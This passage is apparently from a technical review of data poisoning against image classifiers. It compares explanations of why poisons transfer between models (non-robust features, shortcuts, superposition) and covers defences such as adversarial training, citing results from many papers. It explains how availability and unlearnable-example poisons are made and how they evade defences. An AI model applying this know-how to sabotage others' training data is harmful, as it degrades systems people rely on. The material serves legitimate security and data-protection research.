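| Untargeted, 8/255 | 11.0 | 6.3 | 7.0 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Class-targeted, 8/255 | 7.0 | 7.3 | 7.1 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| Untargeted, 8/255, with the surrogate's labels | 75.0 | 79.0 | 77.7 | 78.6 | 74.3 |

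At 8/255, untargeted and class-targeted poisons do similar damage on CIFAR-10, but class-targeted poisons do far more on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 reached 66.6% accuracy when trained on clean data, 36.6% with untargeted poisons and 1.5% with class-targeted ones. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push images towards a small number of classes. An ostrich pattern predicts the label "hen" very well if only hens carry it, but if pictures of hens, buses and teapots all carry it, it does little to predict the label and the victim may ignore it.

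Untargeted poisons are also less reliable. Their effect varied with the random starting perturbation, and Fowl and colleagues report results for one of their better sets of poisons. As with other availability attacks, leaving a small share of the data clean restored most of the lost accuracy. With 10% of CIFAR-10 left clean, accuracy recovered to 85.3%, slightly above the 82.3% from training on that 10% alone.

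### Which victims should be vulnerable

If this view is right, transfer depends on whether the victim learns the features in the poison. The victim's weights and training gradients matter only because they affect which features it learns, and two networks can compute the same feature with quite different weights. The view also suggests why input gradients align, which the formula of Demontis and colleagues does not explain. Networks that rely on the same patterns should be sensitive to similar changes in an image.

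Fowl and colleagues' poisons do transfer broadly. The researchers tested poisons from five surrogate architectures, including a small convolutional network, on the five victims in the table. All 25 combinations left accuracy between 6% and 24%. Using a surrogate with the victim's architecture didn't strengthen the attack on VGG19, which reached 20.9% accuracy on poisons from another VGG19 but only 11.0% on poisons from a ResNet-18. However, the attack altered every training image, so this broad transfer may not extend to an attacker who can alter only 1%.

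A more specific prediction is that the victims that learn most from the relabelled images should be damaged most by the poisons. In the table, VGG19 learned relatively little from the relabelled images and was the hardest to damage at 4/255, as predicted, but MobileNet-V2 learned even less and was the easiest to damage. Fowl and colleagues didn't design the experiment to test this, and the differences in what the networks learned are small.

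The view could also account for the uneven transfer between VGG11 and ResNet-18 in Chen and colleagues' car experiments. Perhaps ResNet-18 learns most of VGG11's features and many others, so poisons from VGG11 work on both. But the VGG19 result fits this explanation poorly, because ResNet-18 was the better surrogate in that case.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing useful

Nakkiran's main argument was that some adversarial examples are just "bugs", meaning quirks of one network that carry no useful feature. To make them, Nakkiran looked for small changes that fooled one ResNet-18 while ten others still gave the correct answer. In notation, the attack minimizes

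$$\ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y_{\mathrm{false}}\big)+\frac1{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\ell\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

With a cap of 8/255, these changes fooled the original network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained one only 0.8% of the time. An ordinary attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time. The changes also failed the relabelling test. A network trained on the changed images with shifted labels scored 2.5% on clean images and gave the shifted label 75.9% of the time, so it had learned the visible content.

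In a reply published with Nakkiran's comment, Ilyas and colleagues say they never claimed that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also argue that the result strengthens the link to transfer, because the examples that didn't transfer were the ones from which networks learned nothing useful. This seems right about transfer, but the second term in Nakkiran's formula rewards changes that make the other networks more confident in the true class. The images may therefore carry extra features of that class, which would also push the new network towards the shifted labels.

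In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced both experiments and measured how common the two kinds are. They compared the average prediction of four separately trained networks before and after an attack on a fifth. If the average hardly changed, they counted the attack as a bug. Bugs made up a sizeable share of successful attacks when the perturbations were very small, while larger perturbations mostly changed shared features. This measure can't independently show that shared features cause transfer, because it identifies them by their effect on other networks.

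The way the images respond to augmentation provides some independent support. After random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their false class 95% of the time, while 86% of the non-transferable ones returned to the true class. Crawford and colleagues also found that SAM protects models mainly against bugs, so some of the benefit of flatness might come from avoiding patterns that only one network responds to.

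The features that models share may instead be ones people can recognize. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, by Ma, Farahmand and colleagues, cites evidence for this, and evidence that imperceptible features tend to be specific to one model. When Ma and colleagues fine-tuned surrogates to agree with the predictions of a separately trained network, evasion attacks transferred better. The new perturbations contained more coarse patterns, which they associate with recognizable content. But fine-tuning also shrank a ResNet-50's input gradients by about 40%, so a smoother surrogate could explain some of the improvement.

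### Features that depend on the training method

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features are useful outside training with labels. They used supervised networks to extract robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10, then trained new networks on each version with four methods. One method used labels, and the other three trained networks to match altered copies of the same image, fill in missing patches, or remove noise.

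Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to what each network had learned and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved with natural images. The lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features, even though the non-robust features worked well in supervised training. Evasion attacks likewise transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same.

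This is a serious objection to the claim that every model learns these features. It is a weaker objection to the explanation of Fowl and colleagues' results, because their surrogates and victims all learned from labels. Given Li and colleagues' evidence, a poisoner should worry more about the victim's training method than its architecture.

Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts tied to one training method. But the relabelled poisons taught a network to classify clean images, which a pattern unrelated to those images, such as an arbitrary mark added to every dog, couldn't do. Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, also tested how small changes to a layer's weights affect the training loss. The changes usually had little effect with availability attacks, including error-minimizing poisons, except with Fowl and colleagues' poisons.

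### Overlapping features inside the network

Recent work traces adversarial examples to the way networks store features. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. If $a_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ and $v_i$ its direction, of length 1, then reading off feature $j$ from the network's internal state $h$ gives

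$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\ne j}a_i\,v_j^{\top}v_i.$$

The sum is interference from the other features. If 50 features each overlap with feature $j$ by 0.1, an attacker who strengthens each of them by 0.1 raises the reading for $j$ by 0.5 without adding any of $j$ itself.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that small networks with more superposition were easier to attack, and that training them to resist attacks reduced superposition. In a ResNet-18, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not manipulate it. They suggest that the relabelling experiment works because adversarial examples contain interfering combinations of useful features. If so, its result can be explained without a separate set of fragile patterns in the data.

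In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained small networks to compress several classes into fewer dimensions, and varied which inputs tended to occur together. With independent inputs, networks from different random starts arranged the classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. With strongly correlated inputs, the arrangements were nearly identical, and 98% of attacks transferred. The networks solved the task more than 95% of the time in every case, so learning the same classes was not enough for attacks to transfer; the networks also had to arrange those classes similarly.

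The evidence from image classifiers is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues predicted an attack's side effects on other classes well when a vision transformer had to fit the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two dimensions (correlation 0.89), but poorly when it had ten dimensions (0.16). They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but not necessary. Their experiments cover only evasion, where the victim's arrangement of features is already fixed. A poisoned victim forms its arrangement while it trains on the altured images, so a poison might not need to match the surrogate's arrangement as closely.

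## The view that poisons transfer as simple shortcuts

On the shortcut view, a poison only has to add a pattern that identifies the label and is easier to learn than the content of the picture. It may not need to contain any feature of real images. Victims trained on the poison do badly on clean test images, where the pattern is missing, even if they have little in common with the surrogate.

### Unlearnable examples

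Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, wanted to let people publish photographs that nobody could usefully train on, so the "attacker" here is the owner of the data. Their method is error minimization, which He and colleagues later strengthened with SAPA. It adjusts the surrogate's weights and the perturbations to lower the same training loss:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\delta_i}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

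The method alternates between training the surrogate for a few steps and updating the perturbations, and stops once the surrogate classifies nearly all the perturbed images correctly. Huang and colleagues reason that a model has nothing to learn from an image with almost no loss.

The researchers designed perturbations of at most 8/255 on a ResNet-18. When each CIFAR-10 image had its own perturbation, victims' accuracy on clean images fell to about 20% for ResNet-18, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121, and to 29.0% for VGG-11. When all the images in a class shared one perturbation, accuracy fell to between 13% and 17% for all four. The researchers also paired similar ImageNet and CIFAR-10 classes, and shared perturbations designed on ImageNet then reduced the accuracy of CIFAR-10 victims to around 10%.

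A victim starting from random weights has a high loss on these images, so it must learn something before the loss can fall. The idea that the images leave nothing to learn is therefore incomplete. Huang and colleagues found that random noise does a lot of damage if every image in a class gets the same noise, although stopping training early avoids much of it. That noise identifies the class, even though it doesn't minimize any model's loss in advance.

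### Patterns that a linear classifier can detect

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, looked for a property that different availability attacks share. They separated the perturbations from the images, gave each perturbation its image's label, and fitted a linear classifier to the pixel values. It correctly classified every perturbation from error minimization, DeepConfuse, Yuan and Wu's kernel-based attack and Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted attack, and 91.5% of those from Fowl and colleagues' untargeted attack. The same kind of classifier fitted only 49.9% of the labels on clean CIFAR-10 images.

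A small example shows how a pattern too faint to see can be so easy to detect. Suppose the attacker gives every picture of a dog the same pattern, which raises or lowers each of the 3,072 colour values by 8/255. A classifier can multiply each value by the pattern's sign at that position and add up the results. The pattern shifts this matched sum by

$$3{,}072\times\frac{8}{255}\approx 96.$$

If the rest of the image acts as independent noise around the average picture, with a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, the sum has a standard deviation of only $0.25\sqrt{3{,}072}\approx 14$. The pattern shifts the sum by seven times that amount, although it is only one-eighth as large as the noise at any single position. Another class's pattern, with unrelated signs, typically shifts the sum by less than 2.

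Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are correlated, but a random pattern of signs largely cancels their smooth variation, so the spread should be similar. This doesn't prove that victim models rely on such patterns, because the perturbations might be linearly separable by class and still cause harm in some other way.

### Poisons made without a surrogate

Yu and colleagues tested whether separable patterns are enough to poison a model by generating some from random numbers, without a surrogate or any images. They drew points clustered by class, enlarged each coordinate into a patch of 8 × 8 pixels, and scaled down the values to make the perturbation faint. After training on CIFAR-10 images with this noise added, ResNet-18 reached 13.5% accuracy on clean images, ResNet-50 14.9%, DenseNet-121 10.6% and VGG-11 28.3%. Generating the noise took less than three seconds, compared with about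 an hour for error minimization.

The patches were necessary because, without them, victims that randomly cropped and flipped their images kept high accuracy. In the example above, shifting the image by one pixel misaligns a pattern with independent signs, and the matched sum falls from 96 to about zero on average. If each sign fills an 8 × 8 patch, seven-eighths of the values still match after the shift, and the sum stays around 84. Whether a pattern is easy to learn therefore depends partly on how the victim trains.

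*Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning* (Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, 2022) introduced a different kind of surrogate-free noise, in which a fixed rule calculates each value from its neighbours. Suppose each number is the average of the previous two. Starting with 4 and 0 gives 4, 0, 2, 1, 1.5, while starting with −2 and 6 gives −2, 6, 2, 4, 3. The sequences look unrelated, but in both, subtracting each number from the average of the two before it always gives zero.

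The actual noise uses a 3 × 3 window and different rules for each class. A small filter can check whether a patch of noise follows a given rule. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed that a three-layer convolutional network with hand-set weights can classify the noise perfectly. They used the same set of rules to poison three datasets.

Strictly speaking, these poisons don't transfer, because there is no surrogate to transfer from. But they weaken the argument that broad transfer is evidence of aligned gradients. If random patterns can ruin a ResNet, a VGG and a DenseNet, a surrogate-made poison that works on all three doesn't show that the surrogate's gradients resemble theirs. The formula of Demontis and colleagues could still be correct for small changes to a poison. The victim's training gradients must still move its weights towards the mistake, but the attacker can arrange this without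 a surrogate.

Other work suggests that when a surrogate is used, it can be very simple. *Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (2026) builds unlearnable data for deep networks using only linear classifiers as surrogates. *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* (2022) adapts perturbations from CIFAR-10 to other datasets and argues that they still work because they remain linearly separable.

### Evidence against a purely linear explanation

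In a later paper, *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?* (2023), Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues showed that a poison doesn't have to be linearly separable to work. A linear classifier could fit only 39.6% of the labels for autoregressive noise, compared with 53.9% for clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on the poisoned images reached only 13.8% accuracy.

Linear classifiers struggle because of how the noise is made. Its starting values are random and centred on zero, so a perturbation and its negative are equally likely. Any weighted sum of the pixels therefore averages zero for every class. A convolutional network can apply the right filter and detect whether the output is close to zero, whether positive or negative, which a linear classifier can't do. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that simplicity may be a better criterion than linear separability.

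They also tested whether linear patterns cause the damage. They fitted a linear classifier to the poisoned images, removed the ten directions it used, and trained a new ResNet-18 on what remained. In a separate test of what poisoned victims had learned, they froze each victim's feature extractor and fitted a new final layer on 5,000 clean images. The table gives percentages for CIFAR-10, and its last column shows the best result from any stage of training.

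| Poison | Linear fit to the perturbations | Victim's accuracy | Accuracy after removing linear directions | Accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error minimization, shared by class | 100 | 14.5 | 90.0 | 34.1 |
| Error minimization, separate for each image | 100 | 24.6 | 65.2 | 39.6 |
| Separable noise of Yu and colleagues | 100 | 25.8 | 88.0 | 43.3 |
| Kernel-based attack | 100 | 40.8 | 82.2 | 57.1 |
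| Fowl and colleagues' attack | 100 | 8.0 | 14.7 | 70.0 |
| Autoregressive noise | 39.6 | 13.8 | 13.0 | 58.7 |

Removing the linear directions restored most of the accuracy for three of the poisons, which is good evidence that victims had relied on linear patterns. It barely helped against Fowl and colleagues' attack, even though that attack's perturbations are perfectly separable on their own. Either these perturbations work mainly through something else, such as the non-robust features that Fowl and colleagues propose, or the linear classifier failed to detect the pattern once mixed with the image content.

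The last column shows that many victims learn more than a shortcut. A network with random weights reached 36.0% after the same treatment, so the victims that reached 57% to 70% had learned useful features that their original final layer didn't use properly. With autoregressive noise, these features were best in the first few epochs and deteriorated later. Error minimization came closest to preventing useful learning altogether.

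### Two measures of unlearnability

*Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* offers an explanation meant to cover both linear and non-linear patterns. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) compare a network's features $Z$ for a clean image with its features $Z'$ for the poisoned version, using their mutual information:

$$I(Z;Z')=H(Z')-H(Z'\mid Z).$$

$H$ measures uncertainty, so mutual information is how much knowing the clean features reduces uncertainty about the poisoned ones. It should be high if the network responds mainly to content that the clean and poisoned inputs share, and low if it responds mainly to the added pattern.

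Across ten altered versions of CIFAR-10, larger drops in mutual information tended to accompany larger drops in accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.78. But the ten include harmless random noise and Zhu and colleagues' own attack, which they designed to reduce mutual information. Without those two, the correlation calculated from the published figures is 0.57, which could be due to chance with only eight attacks. Of those eight, autoregressive noise reduces mutual information the most, but four others reduce accuracy more.

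Zhu and colleagues' attack makes the features of images in the same class more alike, and it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy to 9.95%. A strong shortcut would also make those features more alike, so the result fits both the shortcut account and the mutual information account. Mutual information is perhaps better seen as a measure of how far a shortcut has displaced the images' content than as a rival explanation.

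Ye and colleagues turn their test of small weight changes into a formal measure, "sharpness-aware learnability", which for layer $l$ is

$$\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\varepsilon}\big|J(w_l+v)-J(w_l)\big|,$$

where $J$ is the training loss and the other layers stay fixed. If this is small, they argue, training steps on that layer achieve little. Their overall score, the "unlearnable distance", compares these values between networks trained on clean and poisoned data. A low value could also be a consequence of a shortcut, since a network that has already fitted its data easily may have a very flat loss.

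Their experiments with other tasks support the shortcut view more directly. On a dataset that combines scene classification with tasks such as estimating depth and dividing the image into regions, existing poisons barely hurt performance. A pattern that identifies an image's class doesn't help predict the depth of each pixel, so the network still has to learn the image's content.

### Victims with other architectures

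If shortcuts are easy for any network, poisons should also work on networks built very differently from the surrogate. In *FUSE*, Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested CIFAR-10 poisons made on a ResNet-18. Error minimization reduced accuracy to 24% on two vision transformers, ViT and Swin-T, and to 12% on MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolution nor attention. The poisons from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* transferred less consistently, reducing accuracy to 13.4% on ResNet-50 but only to 49.8% on Swin-T.

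Many of these shortcuts depend on fine detail. When Cai and colleagues blurred the poisoned images with a low-pass filter before training, a ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 54.2% for Yu and colleagues' noise, and from 16.4% to 23.6% for error minimization. Their method, FUSE, randomly removes bands of coarse or fine detail while it designs the perturbations, so that the remaining bands work without them. FUSE kept accuracy near 10% with or without the filter, and at or below 15.5% on the unfamiliar architectures.

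Zhu and colleagues found that linear classifiers trained on unlearnable examples still reached more than 30% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, while deep networks fell to around 10%. This is puzzling on the shortcut view, because a linear classifier can easily detect the poison's patterns, yet they do it relatively little harm. One reason is that linear classifiers have less accuracy to lose. Zhu and colleagues add that a linear classifier works directly on the pixels, which the poison can change only slightly, whereas the layers of a deep network can amplify the change. The shortcut view therefore has to explain why a network stops using the image content, as well as why it learns the pattern.

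### Pretrained victims

A pretrained network already has features that describe the content of images, so an arbitrary pattern may no longer be the easiest thing to learn. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Priors Backfire* by fully fine-tuning ResNet-18s pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives the networks' percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. With unpoisoned training data, the pretrained network reached 84.1%.

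| Poison | Victim trained from scratch | Pretrained victim | Pretrained victim and surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error minimization | 16.4 | 61.8 | 59.8 |
| *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* | 10.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 |
| Robust error minimization | 15.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| Separable noise of Yu and colleagues | 13.5 | 54.2 | No surrogate |
| GUE, which trains a network to generate perturbations | 13.3 | 23.2 | Not tested |
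| BAIT, Li and colleagues' method | 10.2 | Not tested | 14.4 |

*Transferable Unlearnable Examples* lost nearly all its effect against pretrained victims. GUE is at most a partial exception, since a pretrained ResNet-50 reached 71.4% accuracy on its poisons. A mismatch between surrogate and victim explains little of the failure for most of these methods. When Li and colleagues retested three of them with a pretrained surrogate, two hardly improved. When they gradually replaced the victim's pretrained layers with randomly initialized ones, the poison regained its effect, as the shortcut view predicts.

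BAIT designs each class's pattern to override the content of a picture. The surrogate must assign the pattern's class to pictures of something else, so it must classify a picture of a dog with the "ship" pattern as a ship. BAIT held victim accuracy to between 14% and 22% on four pretrained architectures when the surrogate and victim had the same architecture. Poisons from an ImageNet-pretrained surrogate also reduced the accuracy of a victim pretrained on CIFAR-100 to 20.6%.

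Freezing some of the pretrained layers shows where the resistance comes from. In *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) divided a ResNet-18 into four blocks and froze either the first two or the last two. The table again gives accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

| Training data | All layers trained from scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
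| Clean | 93.4 | 93.4 | 90.5 |
| Error minimization | 18.5 | 43.2 | 64.9 |
| Kernel-based attack | 11.8 | 14.6 | 67.1 |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.9 | 12.4 | 79.3 |

Autoregressive noise kept its full effect when the later blocks were frozen but lost most of it when the early blocks were frozen. Wang and colleagues explain that pretrained early layers respond mostly to the coarse structure of natural images, while the perturbations are largely finer detail. In the frozen early blocks, the features of clean and poisoned images had a cosine similarity above 0.98, which means that little of the perturbation reached the layers that were still learning.

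Designing perturbations for particular pretrained weights helped, but the poisons then depended on those weights. With one set of poisons, a victim with the same starting weights reached only 28% accuracy, while victims with other pretrained weights reached 45% or more. Wang and colleagues instead make the surrogate's early features resemble those of a pretrained reference network while designing the poison. With ImageNet-pretrained early layers frozen, victims reached 33.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under this method, compared with 46.9% under the next best. Pretraining that made the early layers more selective for image content raised victim accuracy under the new method to as much as 55.3%.

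The newer methods still have little effect on some large pretrained models. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the last part of the image encoder in CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and text, and left the rest frozen. Older poisons lowered its CIFAR-10 accuracy from 90.5% by less than one percentage point, and FUSE lowered it by 4.3 points. Even with FUSE, the model scored higher than the 79.2% it had reached before fine-tuning, so it had learned something useful from the poisoned images.

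The surrogate therefore matters when the victim is pretrained. An arbitrary pattern is enough to mislead a network that starts from random weights, but to mislead a pretrained network, the pattern has to suit the features in its existing layers. For pretrained victims, the shortcut view is thus closer to the view that transfer depends on a shared feature extractor.

### Poisoning only part of the data

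Like other availability attacks, unlearnable examples lose most of their effect on overall accuracy when some of the data is clean. Huang and colleagues used error minimization to alter different shares of CIFAR-10's images, chosen at random. They then compared ResNet-18s trained on each mixture with networks trained on only its clean images.

| Share of images poisoned | Accuracy with all the images | Accuracy with only the clean images |
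|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 40% | 93.1% | 92.6% |
| 60% | 91.9% | 89.8% |
| 80% | 86.9% | 84.3% |
| 100% | 19.9% | No clean images |

The poisoned images can still be nearly useless for training. At 80% poisoning, adding 40,000 of them to 10,000 clean images improved accuracy by only 2.6 percentage points. But the network still learned the content of the clean images, since it can't classify them by the added pattern, and this lets it recognize clean test images too.

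The share of each class that is poisoned matters more than the share of the whole dataset. When Yu and colleagues added their noise to all the images in one CIFAR-10 class, or 10% of the data, the victim recognized only 2.7% of clean test images from that class but 94.7% from the others. No clean training images were left to connect that class's content with its label. In a similar face recognition test, Huang and colleagues altered every training photograph of 50 of the 10,575 people. The victim identified those 50 people in 16% of clean photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. It could still tell fairly well whether two photographs showed the same one of those 50 people, because it had learned general facial features from the clean training photographs of the others.

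Shortcuts are a poor explanation for targeted attacks that alter 1% of the data, because shortcut poisoning requires altering nearly all of a class. The target image also carries no added pattern, so learning to use such a pattern would not lead a network to give the target the attacker's label.

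## What adversarially trained surrogates and victims show

Non-robust features and shortcuts can both ruin a victim's accuracy, so a low accuracy doesn't reveal which of them a poison contains. Adversarial training offers a further test. At each training step, the developer looks for the small change to each image that most raises the loss, and trains on the changed image:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\lVert v_i\rVert\le r}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+v_i),\,y_i\big).$$

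The training radius $r$ limits the size of the input changes used in adversarial training, and $r=0$ gives ordinary training. An adversarially trained network gains nothing from a pattern that a change of size $r$ can reverse. If poisons work through such fragile patterns, the network should resist them.

### Why adversarial training limits the damage

Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, prove that it should resist availability attacks. Suppose the attacker changes each image $x$ by $\delta$, with size at most $\varepsilon$, and keeps its correct label. For any classifier $f$,

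$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x),y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\lVert v\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ell\big(f(x+\delta+v),y\big)\Big].$$

The inequality holds because the changes allowed on the right include $v=-\delta$, which restores the clean image, so the worst change gives at least the clean image's loss. Adversarial training with $r=\varepsilon$ lowers the right-hand side, and the clean loss can't exceed it, whichever surrogate the attacker chose.

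The bound holds only if the training radius is at least as large as the perturbation, and it is useful only if the victim achieves a low loss on the right-hand side, on new images as well as the training set. Because the bound concerns average loss, it gives little protection against a targeted attack that changes the prediction for one image, which hardly affects the average. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021) adapts adversarial training to targeted and backdoor attacks.

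Tao and colleagues tested the defence with ResNet-18 victims. The table gives percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images. The perturbations and training changes were each at most 8/255.

| Training data | Ordinary training | Training with random noise | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 94.6 | 94.3 | 85.2 |
| DeepConfuse | 15.8 | 17.1 | 82.8 |
| Adversarial examples aimed at another class | 15.7 | 17.3 | 84.2 |
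| Changes that make the correct label easier to predict | 61.4 | 63.4 | 86.7 |
| One random pattern for each class | 10.1 | 27.6 | 84.6 |

Random noise of the same size barely helped against most of the poisons. In the earlier shortcut example, a faint dog pattern shifted the matched sum by 96. Random noise of up to 8/255 typically shifts that sum by only about 1, because most of the noise cancels out. An adversary can remove the whole 96 by subtracting the pattern.

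He and colleagues found that adversarial training similarly raised accuracy under error-minimizing poisons from 21.2% to 82.0%, and under Fowl and colleagues' attack from 11.9% to 80.3%. With SAPA, which designs poisons to tolerate changes in the surrogate's weights, the figures rose from 10.9% to 73.2% and from 9.6% to 72.5%.

Adversarial training lowers accuracy even on clean data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls by about ten percentage points, from 95% to 85%, according to the earlier studies that He and colleagues cite. We should therefore compare the recovered accuracy of 82.0% with roughly 85%. On that basis, error-minimizing poisons still reduce the victim's accuracy by about 3 points, and the SAPA version reduces it by about 12. SAPA's advantage is consistent with the idea that making a poison robust to weight changes also makes it more robust to pixel changes. But a developer who trains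 adversarially on data that turns out to be clean loses about ten points of accuracy with no poisoning to defend against.

### How the training radius affects each poison

In the dog example, a training radius of 4/255 removes only half of the pattern's effect. The matched sum still shifts by 48, more than three times its natural spread of 14. A perfectly regular shortcut should thus keep working until the training radius is close to the perturbation's size, while a non-robust feature should stop working at a much smaller radius.

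In *Robust Unlearnable Examples*, Fu, He and colleagues (2022) varied the radius and kept the perturbation cap at 8/255. The table shows the victims' percentage accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, and all the victims are ResNet-18 models. The last two columns are for their own method, robust error minimization, with two different surrogates.

| Victim's training radius | Clean data | Error minimization | Class-targeted adversarial examples | Kernel-based attack | Robust method, surrogate radius 2/255 | Robust method, surrogate radius 4/255 |
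|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.7 | 13.2 | 22.5 | 16.3 | 20.6 | 27.1 |
| 1/255 | 93.7 | 22.1 | 92.2 | 41.5 | 22.6 | 28.2 |
| 2/255 | 92.4 | 71.4 | 90.5 | 85.1 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
| 3/255 | 90.9 | 87.7 | 89.6 | 89.4 | 46.2 | 35.8 |
| 4/255 | 89.5 | 88.6 | 88.0 | 89.0 | 75.1 | 48.2 |

Adversarial training at a radius of 1/255 removed almost all the effect of Fowl and colleagues' class-targeted adversarial examples and lowered accuracy on clean data by only one point. This is good evidence that these poisons work through non-robust features. Error-minimizing poisons kept most of their effect at 1/255, as sturdier shortcuts should, but almost none at 4/255, so they are much more fragile than the perfectly regular pattern in the example.

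The contrast isn't consistent across datasets. On CIFAR-100, error minimization also failed at 1/255, leaving accuracy at 71.5%, compared with 71.9% on clean data. This may be due more to how the perturbations were made than to shortcuts in general, since a version that averaged over random crops and flips reduced accuracy to 9.5%.

However, some shortcuts are evidently as fragile as non-robust features. In another experiment, Tao and colleagues limited the overall length of each perturbation to 0.5 instead of capping the change to each pixel. Random class patterns, which are about as pure a shortcut as an attacker can make, were the easiest to defend against. Adversarial training at a radius of about 0.1 removed much of their effect, while the best radius was about 0.25 for adversarial examples designed separately for each image. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that autoregressive noise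 also became less effective, even at training radii smaller than the perturbation.

Other patterns are not fragile. Tao and colleagues used images that join a handwritten digit to a CIFAR-10 photograph, where either half predicts the label. Ordinary networks relied on the digit alone, so their accuracy fell to about 49%, no better than guessing, when the digits were random. Adversarial training that allowed the same limited change to every pixel didn't help. When the adversary could change the digit freely but not the photograph, accuracy with random digits rose to about 90%. Adversarial training therefore removes a pattern only if the allowed changes can cancel it. A victim's recovery under adversarial training is evidence that the poison was weak relative to the training radius, but not that the poison contained features of real images.

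### Making shortcuts that survive

Fu and colleagues argue that error minimization fails because adversarial training raises the loss again on images the attacker had made easy to fit. Their robust version includes the adversary in the surrogate's training:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \max_{\lVert v_i\rVert\le r_s}\ \ell\big(f_w(x_i+\delta_i+v_i),\,y_i\big).$$

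The attacker now looks for a perturbation $\delta_i$ that keeps the loss low even after the worst change $v_i$ within the surrogate's radius $r_s$. If $r_s$ is at least the poison's radius $\varepsilon$, then the change $v_i$ can undo any $\delta_i$. Tao and colleagues' bound rests on this argument. Fu and colleagues therefore keep $r_s$ smaller than $\varepsilon$.

Even with a robust surrogate, the attack had to average over random crops and flips to work against adversarially trained victims. Without this averaging, victims trained with a radius of 4/255 reached 89.4% accuracy, about the same as on clean data. The same poisons still held ordinary victims to 18.6%, so the averaging mattered far more for adversarially trained victims.

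*Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) gives some theoretical support for the idea that shortcuts can survive adversarial training. It proves that if the perturbation cap is more than four times the victim's radius, some poison can make the training set linearly separable even after adversarial training perturbs the examples, which leaves the victim an easy pattern to learn. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any particular poison will survive. At a ratio of exactly four, victims in the table reached from 25% to 91% accuracy, depending on the attack.

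These shortcuts transfer unevenly. With an adversarial training radius of 4/255 for both the ResNet-18 surrogate and the victims, the robust method held accuracy to 40.7% on ResNet-50 and 65.2% on VGG-16, but DenseNet-121 reached 81.5%, close to its 83.3% on clean data. Fu and colleagues suggest that DenseNet-121 is poorly suited to adversarial training. An ordinarily trained DenseNet-121 also resisted the random class patterns of Tao and colleagues, who think architectures may be biased toward different simple patterns. But Yu and colleagues' separable noise worked on DenseNet-121, so the architecture can still learn shortcuts.

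As with ordinary victims, leaving some of the data clean largely defeats the attack. When Fu and colleagues left 20% of CIFAR-10 clean, victims adversarially trained with a radius of 4/255 reached 88.1% accuracy. Training on the clean images alone gave 79.4%, so these victims had learned a good deal from the poisoned images.

### Attacks with no size advantage

Fu and colleagues' attacks need a perturbation larger than the victim's training radius. *Fooling Adversarial Training with Inducing Noise* (2021) also designs poisons on an adversarially trained surrogate, and illustrates them with a perturbation cap of 32/255, four times the usual limit. In two other papers, the attacked victims' training radius equals the perturbation cap.

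Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, try to reduce the victim's resistance to evasion attacks instead of its accuracy on clean images. In the earlier example of a non-robust feature, certain pixels were 0.01 brighter than average in pictures of dogs and 0.01 darker in pictures of cats. Adversarial training with a radius of 0.02 teaches a network to ignore this difference. But suppose the attacker first brightens those pixels by another 0.02 in the training pictures of dogs and darkens them by 0.02 in those of cats. The difference grows to 0.03, and the training adversary can reduce it only to 0.01, so the pattern still predicts the label and the network learns to use it. In clean test images the difference is only 0.01, so an evasion attack of 0.02 reverses it.

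A training radius of 0.03 would neutralize this poison. In general, the earlier bound applies when the training radius is at least twice the perturbation size, because an evasion attack of size $\varepsilon$ on a clean image produces an image within $2\varepsilon$ of the poisoned version.

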